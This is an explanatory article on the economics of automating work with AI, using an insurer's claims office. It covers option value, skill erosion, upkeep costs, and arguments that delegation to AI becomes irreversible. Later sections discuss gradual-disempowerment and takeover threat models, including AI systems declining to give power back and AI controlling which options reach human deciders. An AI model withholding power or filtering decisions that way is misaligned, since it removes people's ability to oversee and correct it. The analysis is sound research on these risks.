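*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that pays once to start producing and again to stop, and can't recover either payment. The price of its product moves unpredictably. If the firm starts as soon as production looks profitable, the price may fall and it may lose what it paid to start, so it waits for a price well above its costs. Once producing, it tolerates some losses before it stops, because the price may recover. Between the price at which it would start and the price at which it would stop, the firm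 keeps doing whatever it was already doing. The benefit of being able to decide later, with more information, is called option value.

Dixit found that this range is wide even when the sunk costs are small. *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags* (Sødal, 2001) gives an example in which production costs 20 a year and starting or stopping costs 1. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a firm using simple accounting would start at a price of 20.05 and stop at 19.95. If the price has a yearly volatility of 5 percent, the firm does best to start at 21.21 and stop at 18.88.

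The same model fits the claims office if we treat the AI fee that human assessors save as their "product". Suppose an assessor costs $100,000 a year, the AI works equally well, and only the AI's price changes, with a volatility of 20 percent a year and no trend. Automating a post costs $50,000. The table shows how expensive the AI must become before the insurer returns the work to people, if the cost of return stays at its level after one, three or ten years. The figures are illustrative calculations, not published results.

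| Years automated | Cost of return per post | Yearly AI price that justifies a return, simple accounting | Yearly AI price that justifies a return, with option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $52,000 | $105,000 | $141,000 |
| 3 | $119,000 | $112,000 | $156,000 |
| 10 | $190,000 | $119,000 | $170,000 |

An insurer that pays $130,000 a year for AI that replaces a $100,000 assessor may therefore be acting rationally, since the price could fall again. The exact figures depend on how prices move. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that, for a broad class of price processes, the range of prices at which a firm does not switch tends to widen as sunk costs grow, but the effect of volatility depends on the type of uncertainty.

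### When the cost of return keeps rising

In Dixit's model, starting production costs the same however long the firm has been idle. At the claims office, the cost of return grows faster than the discount rate until

T = (1/λA) · ln(1 + λA/r)

or about 4.6 years. Before then, the rising cost is a reason to decide quickly, so the insurer should return the work in year one at a price somewhat below $141,000. After that, waiting becomes attractive again, and the insurer may put off the decision indefinitely.

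An insurer that foresees the cost of returning work to people should wait for a slightly lower AI price before it automates. If returning a post to a person would cost $52,000, the insurer should automate once the AI's price falls to $72,000 a year, but if it would cost $190,000, the insurer should wait until the price reaches $68,000. The cost of return has little influence on the decision to automate because a return lies years ahead and may never happen.

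### Deployment without a way back

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies option value to AI. A firm can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait to see how much AI improves. Deployment has a sunk cost and may capture only part of later improvements. A pilot costs less and teaches the firm how to use AI. After either piloting or waiting, the firm can still decide not to deploy.

Tewari proves that more uncertainty about future AI makes waiting and piloting more valuable but doesn't change the value of deploying now, provided the expected quality stays the same. Waiting lets a firm avoid the bad outcomes, which it would have to accept along with the good ones once it had deployed.

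This result depends on the assumption in Tewari's model that a firm can abandon a pilot but not a deployment, and has no human process to return to. Suppose that AI work in each post will be worth either 1.4 or 0.6 expert-years a year, with equal probability. An insurer that can't reverse gets 1.0 on average. If it could return to its experts at no cost whenever the AI turned out badly, it would get 1.2 on average. The ability to reverse is worth 0.2 expert-years per post each year, and would be worth more if the two outcomes were further apart. Rising reversal costs gradually remove this benefit, and upkeep (continuing spending on practice, staff and records) preserves part of it.

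### Managers who see the loss coming

Even a manager who understands this may not pay for upkeep. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a decision-maker who chooses how much a worker uses AI and who fully foresees the loss of skill. If u is the share of work done with AI and S is the worker's skill, output is

y = (1 − u)·S + (α + β·S − γ·u)·u

The first term is what the worker produces alone. In the second, α is the part of AI's contribution that doesn't depend on skill, β is how much skill adds to AI-assisted work, and γ makes each extra bit of AI use less productive than the last. Skill follows

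dS/dt = κ·[(1 − u)·S̄ − S]

where S̄ is the worker's potential and κ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. If u stays constant, skill settles at (1 − u)·S̄, so someone who uses AI for a quarter of their work ends a quarter below their potential.

Caosun and Aral compare a manager who plans three years ahead with a worker who plans ten years ahead. The manager chooses an AI share of 0.26 and the worker chooses 0.14. In the long run, skill falls to 0.75 of potential under the manager's choice and 0.86 under the worker's.

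With γ set to 1, which reproduces these published shares, output jumps by about 24 percent when the manager introduces AI. It then declines as skill fades, drops below its old level after about 4.7 years and ends about 6 percent below it. These output figures are calculated from the published equations. A manager who stays three years leaves before output falls below its old level, which explains the manager's choice. The worker's own choice also ends in a loss, of about 1 percent, because early gains are worth more than later ones at ordinary discount rates. By the claims office measure of reversal cost, regaining the lost skill would take 0.85 expert-years of output per worker under the manager's policy and 0.46 under the worker's.

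Warning managers about skill loss therefore won't change much, as Caosun and Aral point out, because the managers in their model already know about it. They suggest paying part of a manager's bonus later, based on how the skills of the people they supervised develop. They use the term "augmentation trap" for cases where the decision-maker's choice leaves a worker worse off over a lifetime than never having used AI. In the example, the early gains are just large enough to prevent this. But the worker does end up worse off if they also value skill, for its own sake or for help in finding another job, at as little as 4 percent of an expert's output.

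When AI work depends little on skill (β below 1), the decision-maker's best policy can send workers to opposite extremes. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, workers who start above a third of their potential eventually reach it in full, while those who start below a third delegate everything and lose their skill. People become dependent in the models of Huang and Vishnoi and of Lambiotte because they respond to current results, but in Caosun and Aral's model it happens because a decision-maker who plans ahead judges that training the weaker worker isn't worthwhile. The threshold is higher when the manager is more impatient, so more juniors fall below it.

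In this model, a worker who stops using AI regains half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years through practice alone. Recovery would be harder for a firm that has lost its teachers. Catrinescu builds on this model to simulate a firm, which loses no output until 2032, then 1.5 percent by 2035 and 9 percent by 2050. Its capacity for work that AI can't do falls much sooner. It is down 41 percent by 2035 and 79 percent by 2050. The dates rest on assumed parameters, but they illustrate why a board that watches only output would see no reason to pay for upkeep until late in the decline.

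### Hiring juniors before anyone needs them

One way to keep the return possible is to train juniors whose work the firm doesn't currently need. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, model this as a sequence of decisions by a firm that can't hire trained seniors from outside. Seniors using AI earn the firm 30 per period. Juniors add nothing while seniors are there, and cost 3. Hiring a junior costs 2 and succeeds 91 percent of the time. A junior working without AI has a 35 percent chance per period of becoming ready to replace a senior, and a junior working with AI has a 30 percent chance. Seniors have a 7 percent chance of leaving each period in the model's transitions, though the figure in the text is 93 percent.

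These illustrative calculations use the model to value three hiring plans for a firm that starts with only seniors. The discount factor is 0.9, which Yang and colleagues use in a related model of individual workers. The last column differs only in assuming that juniors can't become seniors once the last senior has left.

| Hiring plan | Value in the published model | Value if juniors need seniors to learn from |
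|---|---|---|
| Never hire juniors | 184 | 184 |
| Hire only after the seniors leave | 251 | 200 |
| Hire now | 259 | 230 |

In the published model, hiring early is worth only about 3 percent more than hiring late, because juniors in the model learn equally fast with or without seniors. If a junior cost slightly more than 4 per period instead of 3, hiring late would be better. If juniors need seniors to learn from, the advantage of hiring early rises to 15 percent. The value of this kind of upkeep therefore depends mainly on whether people can learn the work without a teacher. In the best plan, the juniors work without AI while the seniors use it, since the firm doesn't yet need the juniors' output.

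### What upkeep would cost the claims office

The insurer could also keep its existing assessors in practice. Suppose AI work is worth 1.2 expert-years per post each year, so the insurer has no reason yet to return the work to people. Suppose also that it wants a fifth of claims assessed by hand. It could ask all 100 people to work without AI one day a week, or ask 20 of them to work without it all the time.

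If everyone does a share q of the work by hand, skill grows during that share and fades during the rest. It settles at

q·λH / (q·λH + (1 − q)·λA)

which is 0.29 for q = 0.2. Each person then does a fifth of their work at 0.29 instead of 1.2, which costs 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.29), or 0.18 expert-years a year. If 20 people work entirely by hand, they stay at full skill and the others eventually lose theirs. Average skill is then 0.20, but the cost is only 0.2 × (1.2 − 1), or 0.04 per post. The table gives this reference's own calculations for the long run, with an expert-year worth $100,000 and no staff turnover.

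| | Everyone works by hand one day a week | 20 people always work by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average skill kept | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Yearly cost of upkeep | $1.8 million | $0.4 million |
| Cost of a full return ($20 million without upkeep) | $14.1 million | $16.0 million |
| Yearly chance of a return above which upkeep pays | 31% | 10% |

The last row treats upkeep as an insurance premium, which is worth paying if the yearly chance of a return multiplied by the saving exceeds the yearly cost. Weekly practice keeps more skill on average, but it would be worth its cost only if the insurer expected to take the work back within about three years. A separate group of assessors costs less than a quarter as much because its members do the work well, while everyone in the weekly scheme does it badly.

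The group of 20 can also teach. If a regulator ordered a full return when too few former assessors were left to train recruits, the return would cost the insurer $40 million without the 20 assessors and $24 million less with them. On those numbers, keeping them pays if the yearly chance of such an order is above 1.7 percent. Weekly practice would instead leave an office full of people at 0.29, none of whom could explain a disputed injury claim.

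Turnover makes the group more expensive. If 10 percent of its members leave each year and recruits replace them, some members are always still learning, and the group's average skill is about 0.83. The yearly cost rises to about $0.7 million. The chance of a return needed to justify that cost rises to 22 percent in the ordinary case and about 3 percent in the case of a forced return without teachers.

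A manager with a short horizon would still be reluctant to pay for the group, because the spending starts at once and most of the benefit comes after the manager has left. The group lowers the cost of return by only $1.0 million after one year, because the other assessors are still fairly skilled, and by $3.8 million after ten years.

Upkeep also becomes more expensive as AI improves. If AI work were worth 2.0, the group of 20 would cost $2 million a year, and the insurer would be less likely to want its assessors back. *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit* (Guerra, Kort and colleagues, 2018) finds something similar for firms that can either mothball a plant and reopen it later or abandon it for good. A firm close to giving up may abandon the plant if prices fall further, but mothball it if they rise. For the insurer, this suggests that upkeep makes sense while AI is only moderately better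 than people, but that it may be rational to lose the skill if AI is far ahead.

### Does a fifth of the time preserve enough skill?

*The enrichment paradox* is more optimistic about mandatory practice. In its simulations, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserves 92 percent more capability than a baseline in which the AI fails 5 percent of the time, and the paper concludes that such a rule would preserve most human capability. But skill would still be low if the baseline is the 0.16 that the paper reports elsewhere for the same failure rate. Practice would then raise it to about 0.31, close to the 0.29 at the claims office.

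The paper's equations are less encouraging than its simulations, because in the equations people with little skill learn slowly. At the baseline rates, people who do 20 percent of their work by hand and delegate the rest end with less than 1 percent of their skill. They keep a useful level of skill only if they do more than about 37 percent by hand. The simulated people probably do better because the paper assumes that AI can handle about 70 percent of tasks, which leaves them other work to practise on. An insurer that had automated everything else couldn't rely on the 20 percent figure.

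The claims office formula may also be too pessimistic because it counts how much people practise but not when. People remember more from practice spread over weeks than from the same hours in one block, so an assessor who works by hand every Monday might forget more slowly than the formula predicts. If spacing halved the erosion rate, weekly practice would keep skill at 0.45 instead of 0.29. It would then cost $1.5 million a year, still almost four times as much as the group of 20. The two schemes would cost the same only if one day a week kept everyone at full skill.

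The airline pilots still handled the aircraft well but navigated badly without the computer, which suggests that a little practice doesn't protect every part of a job. The insurer might therefore do better to give its assessors whole difficult claims to decide than a weekly batch of easy ones. Whichever it chose, it would need to test the results, since no study has compared weekly practice with a permanent group of human workers in an office that has automated.

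### Who pays when competitors don't

Keeping the 20 assessors would reduce the insurer's claims output by about 3 percent a year. A competitor that kept none could charge slightly less. If the AI supplier then raised its price for everyone, the competitor could try to hire the 20 assessors away, and the insurer couldn't force them to stay. The insurer would have paid for expertise that benefits the whole industry and would recover only part of the cost.

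Caosun and Aral also conclude that if many firms let the same skills fade, the economy's expertise shrinks and too few people remain to teach, but no single firm has an incentive to prevent it. They leave open whether scarcity would correct this by raising skilled workers' pay. It might, if people noticed early enough to train, but recruits can't train fast enough to fill a shortage within a year or two.

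Workers used to bear most of this cost themselves. Catrinescu estimates that, in a reference team, they financed 93 percent of the cost of building the capability that AI now replaces, though this figure describes who paid, not whether the arrangement was efficient. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues similarly that today's experts get so much out of AI partly because they paid for a long development that AI now lets others avoid. Workers will keep paying only if they expect a job that rewards the skill. An assessor in a city with many insurers has a reason to practise, whereas one whose only possible employer has automated the work has almost none.

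A regulator could make every insurer keep a minimum number of practising assessors. No insurer could then undercut the others by dropping its assessors, and policyholders would pay through slightly higher premiums. Requiring everyone to work one day a week without AI would cost more than four times as much as requiring a fifth of claims to go to a permanent team, and would leave the industry without teachers. Insurers could also pay a levy to run a joint office that assesses some of each member's claims by hand. This would spread the cost and make poaching pointless, since every member would be entitled to use the office's staff. But the office would preserve only general skill in assessment, so each insurer would still have to keep its own manual current and record the reasons for its past rulings.

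The problem is simpler when a single buyer needs the capability. When the US Navy considered paying to keep its submarine yards at work, it had no competitor that could undercut it. A government that considers some human capability essential, such as running a power grid or a hospital without AI, could likewise pay people to do a small amount of that work every year.

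## The argument that delegation to AI becomes permanent

Some writers doubt that anyone will pay for upkeep in time. They worry about decisions as well as tasks, and about whole societies as well as single offices. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People's capacity for a kind of work declines while AI does it.
2. The cost of restoring that capacity rises with time.
3. The reasons to take the work back become clear only late.
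4. Nobody pays for upkeep in the meantime.
5. So by the time people want the work back, they can't have it.

Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* comes closest to making the whole argument. Sahoo imagines governments around 2049 that rely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. AI systems rank information by how much attention it attracts, so visible crises crowd out slow problems. Officials under pressure to respond come to see human deliberation as a delay and leave more decisions to the AI. As they deliberate less, they get worse at it, which gives them more reason to delegate. Eventually people still vote and pass budgets, but nobody has the expertise to challenge the AI's recommendations.

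Sahoo builds on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, administrators and soldiers has reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Those reasons weaken if AI does the work. Firms and countries that refuse to replace people with AI fall behind those that replace them, so the process continues even if nobody wants the result. The paper concludes that this could lead to "an effectively irreversible loss of human influence".

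*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that weak human influence at one date does not show that the loss is irreversible. An argument for permanence must also explain why no realistic way to restore that influence remains.

### Does the decline begin with delegation?

People may be able to stay in charge without keeping every skill that fades with disuse. The capacity in Sahoo's model is an institution's ability to contest and change the AI's recommendations, and someone can often judge a result without being able to produce it. A claims director who has never assessed a claim can see that complaints have doubled, but needs somebody who can assess claims to find out which decisions were wrong. That diagnostic skill may fade early, as the ability to recognise abnormal situations did among the pilots in the 1971 experiment.

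People may also stop acquiring knowledge. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a model in which accurate advice from AI agents gives people less reason to learn things themselves. Shared knowledge shrinks too, because individual learning adds to it. In this model, moderately accurate AI can make people better off, but very accurate AI makes them worse off.

Researchers disagree about when the decline starts. In Sahoo's account, institutions lose capacity because they delegate. Kulveit and colleagues expect part of the loss to come earlier, through "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the human skill, which then makes automation more likely. Skills may also have been falling for unrelated reasons, making people readier to delegate. In the OECD's survey of adult skills, the share of Americans at the lowest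 level of literacy or below rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023, and most of that period came before chatbots were in wide use. But literacy scores are only a rough guide to whether officials could challenge an AI system.

An organisation has less time to return work to people if it stops hiring before it automates. Suppose the insurer stops hiring recruits five years before it hands over its claims. With turnover of 10 percent a year, it has 61 assessors on the day of the handover and runs short of teachers about 18 years later instead of 23. If the assessors' skill has also slipped to 80 percent of an expert's, a budget of one expert-year per post is enough to return the work only within 1.6 years of the handover, compared with 2.3 years for assessors at full skill. An insurer that starts counting on the day it automates would therefore overestimate how long it has. These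 figures, like the others for the claims office in this section, are illustrative.

The remedy also depends on the cause of the decline, because limiting how much work AI may do would not stop a decline that comes from lack of training. The fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI doesn't settle the dispute, since employers may have cut those jobs either because AI already does the work or because they expect it to. A researcher could compare firms that use AI for a task with firms that have only announced plans to. If training fell equally in both, expectations would be the more likely cause.

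### Does the cost keep rising?

Sahoo places the point of no return 15 to 20 years after delegation begins. An institution's capacity C changes each year according to

C(t+1) = C(t) · (1 − δ·D − α)

where D is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation. The rate δ is the loss from delegation, 8 percent a year, and α is a further 9 percent that applies only when the institution leaves its capacity unused. If AI makes every decision from the start, capacity falls by 17 percent a year, which leaves 6 percent after 15 years and 2 percent after 20. With slower rates Sahoo puts the threshold at 40 to 50 years, and with faster ones at 8 to 12.

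This equation has no term for rebuilding, so capacity can never rise, and a loss is as irreversible in the first year as in the twentieth. The threshold therefore has to come from Sahoo's separate claim that rational institutions would at some point refuse to pay for rebuilding. The claims office would refuse only if the AI were nearly as good as an expert or if the teachers left.

The evidence for the rates is weak. Sahoo cites Lewandowsky and colleagues (2009) for the claim that people lose 10 to 20 percent of complex cognitive skills a month without practice, but that paper is titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". As a historical check, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and didn't recover after the financial crisis. Sahoo describes this as a fall from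 86 to 52 percent of total federal spending, which can't be right, because the government spends trillions of dollars a year. Even if the figures were right, a budget that stays low wouldn't show what rebuilding the expertise would cost, because legislators may only prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

The main objection to this premise is that the cost of lost skill levels off, as it does at the claims office and even under the slow-learning law in *The enrichment paradox*. A defense of the premise therefore has to rely on the jump in cost when the last teachers leave.

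AI tutors might prevent that jump. If a tutor were only as good as the missing teachers, the cost of returning 100 posts would stay at $20 million instead of rising to $40 million. A tutor that doubled the normal relearning rate would lower the maximum cost to $10 million and bring a complete novice to 90% of an expert's skill in 2.3 years instead of 4.6.

Nobody has shown that AI tutors can do this for professional judgement. Bastani and colleagues tested two tutors, and even the more careful one did not speed up students' learning. Whether the insurer can use an AI tutor also depends on why it is taking the work back. If its supplier has raised the price of assessing claims, the insurer might still be able to afford a tutor for 100 people. If a regulator has found that the AI undervalues injury claims, the insurer can't trust the same system to teach recruits how to value them.

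Another objection is that skilled people may remain elsewhere, and a few of them could be enough to train new experts. Suppose the whole industry still has ten teachers, each trains nine recruits in 4.6 years, and everyone they train can then teach. There would be 100 experts after one round, 1,000 after two and 10,000 after three, or about 14 years. Real teachers would vary in quality and somebody would have to pay the recruits, but the return would be possible, though slow.

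Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition eliminates such reserves, because firms that keep people lose business to firms that don't. Their discussion of international competition suggests an exception. They warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to preserve human influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. The cautious countries would be weaker, but if they survived the competition, they would still have practising assessors, doctors and engineers who could teach others.

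### Would a warning come in time?

People might not notice the problem because their lives could be improving. In the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy grows, crime falls and public services become more efficient while citizens lose influence over all of them. An insurer could be in a similar position, with satisfied customers and falling costs for 20 years.

However, AI systems often fail early and in public, as they did at Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Sahoo's own theory also predicts that institutions give too much attention to visible failures, so it is odd to expect them to overlook a conspicuous one.

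The best reply is that institutions notice the failure and fix the wrong thing. Klarna hired a few people, and six months later its AI was doing more work than before. According to Sahoo, governments spend their money on responding to each crisis and neglect the expertise that would prevent the next one. An incident keeps it possible to return work to people only if it leads some of them to practise that work, and buying a better AI system after each failure doesn't give them that practice.

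The argument also depends on how often such incidents happen. Suppose that failures serious enough to make the insurer want its assessors back come at random, once every ten years on average. The chance of at least one is only 27 percent within the 3.1 years in which a return would pay for itself, but 90 percent within the 23 years before the insurer runs short of teachers. If failures come every two years on average, the chance within the shorter period rises to 79 percent. The premise that warnings come late is therefore more plausible if "late" means too late for a return to pay for itself than if it means too late for a return to be possible.

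Organisations can adopt AI so quickly that they finish before learning much about how it fails. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The change took about 15 months, slightly less than a recruit at the claims office needs to reach half of an expert's skill.

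This is a company's account of its own product, and it measures who wrote the code, not what the engineers can still do. One employee said they had not written any code in about five months. If engineers lose skill at the claims office's rate, they would lose 12 percent of it in five months without practice, so AI use would have grown much faster than engineers have forgotten how to code.

Anthropic's engineers also still set goals and review what Claude writes. T has begun for writing code, at least for some of them, but not for judging it. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely once AI-written code is as good as theirs, and warns that human review could then become the bottleneck. An automated reviewer already reads every proposed change. If engineers left review entirely to it, they would stop practising the judgement needed to take the work back. Another employee described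 days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

The main effect of fast adoption is that many organisations lose their people at the same time, though individuals don't forget any faster. If insurers automate one after another over 20 years, those that went first can hire teachers from those that went last. They would all run short of teachers at once if they automated within 15 months. But if failures appeared in the first few years after such fast adoption, nearly everyone who used to do the work would still be available. Fast adoption therefore supports the argument for permanence only if the important failures take a decade or more to appear.

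### Will nobody pay for upkeep?

The premise that nobody pays for upkeep is a prediction about incentives, because governments already pay for armies and fire crews they hope not to need, and the insurer could keep a permanent team of 20 assessors for about $0.4 million a year. Sahoo predicts that crises will repeatedly use up the money, and that safeguards such as formal procedures for contesting AI decisions will fail because they depend on the expertise that is disappearing.

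In Sahoo's simulations, however, upkeep is a choice. Ordinary safeguards delay the threshold from about 18 years to about 25. Budgets for long-term work that only a supermajority can change delay it to about 38 years. Capacity recovers under a full package that also reserves some important decisions for human deliberation and limits how far economic power can become political power. The published equation can't produce a recovery, so these results depend on assumptions it doesn't include. They still conflict with the idea that permanence is inevitable, and Sahoo presents the outcome as a choice between two kinds of government.

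Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic about such rules. The more value a rule sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it, so they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps that need international coordination. This is a serious problem for upkeep that reduces a country's economic or military strength, but a smaller one for a team of 20 assessors or a few university departments that keep teaching a skill, because the cost is modest and rivals gain little from it.

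The argument also holds only if nearly everybody neglects to maintain human skills. If one regulator, profession or country keeps enough teachers, others could still return the work to people, though slowly. In a crisis, however, it might need those teachers itself or charge heavily for their help.

### What remains if the cost doesn't grow

If anyone could regain any lost skill overnight at no cost, the insurer would no longer face a deadline, but the problem described in *Gradual Disempowerment* would remain. People would have their skills back in an economy that didn't need them. AI would still be cheaper, governments would still raise most of their taxes from AI companies, and automated security forces could still put down a protest. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. Their case for permanence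 rests mainly on people losing bargaining power, which could happen even if R(T) did not grow. A government that needed its citizens so little might also decide not to pay for returning work to them, even if that were cheap.

If citizens kept their political power, they could vote to pay for returning the work to people, even if the cost rose as it does at the claims office. The work would come back slowly and expensively, unless no one anywhere was left who could teach it. Whether delegation becomes permanent therefore depends less on the rising cost than on whether people keep the power to decide that it is worth paying.

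Growing reversal costs do weaken that power, because a threat to stop using AI is credible only if people can do the work. For the insurer, by simple accounting, the yearly AI price that justifies returning the work to people is about $14,000 a post higher after ten years of automation than after one. Its supplier can therefore charge that much more before the insurer has a reason to leave, even though the AI has not improved. A government that couldn't run its tax office or power grid without AI would have a similar problem on a larger scale.

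In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover control from AI. AI systems would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complex. The first obstacle would remain even if reversal cost nothing.

### Measuring who can decide

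The model behind that interview, by Moon and Boudreaux, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems.

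For example, an insurer's appeals panel might have five seats and decide by majority. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table, calculated for this reference, shows what happens when AI systems take some of the seats.

| Members of the panel | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 people and 2 AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
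| 2 people and 3 AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI systems on the panel, people still hold a majority of the seats, but they can overrule the AI systems only if all three people agree. With three AI systems, people can't overrule them at all. The size of the minimal coalitions doesn't reflect this change, because it stays at three throughout. Size is a useful measure when an organisation removes people without replacing them. If the insurer cut the panel to a single reviewer, a minimal coalition would shrink from three members to one.

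Moon and Boudreaux call the removal of people "disenfranchisement" and the addition of AI members "AI enfranchisement." They also describe agenda control, in which AI systems choose which options reach the people who decide. People could hold all five seats on the panel while an AI system decided which appeals they saw. Counting seats would not reveal this loss of human power. The analysis would also have to include the appeals that the AI had filtered out, because no group of panel members could grant those.

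In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. This would also be true of a firm with one human owner, so the end state has to be read together with the measure of who belongs to the coalition. An organisation reaches this end state as power shifts from one group to another. The three measures describe how power is distributed at a given date, but not how long AI has held it or what replacing the AI would cost.

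If the cost of returning work to people rises over time, whether the directors can reverse the delegation also depends on how long it has lasted. Suppose AI systems hold all five seats on the insurer's panel, but the directors can still appoint people and have $300,000 to retrain them at the claims office's rates. After one year of automation, each replacement costs $52,000, so the directors can afford all five. After three years, each costs $119,000 and they can afford only two, one short of a majority. They can no longer restore a human majority after about 2.3 years, although the panel's membership and their legal powers haven't changed since the first day. With $600,000, they could restore a majority at any time until no teachers were left.

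If the cost of returning work to people grows over time, the directors would find it easy to give an AI system a seat but harder each year to take it back. The loss of power would become harder to reverse at every stage, and in practice it could become permanent long before the coalition model reached its formal end state. The model on its own covers only that extreme case.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions for areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. This could also preserve people's skills, since three people who really decide appeals stay in practice and can train others. If they approve whatever the AI recommends, they meet the requirement without getting the practice. Boudreaux's interview suggests ways to detect this, including checking how often people override the AI and how much time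 they have to decide.
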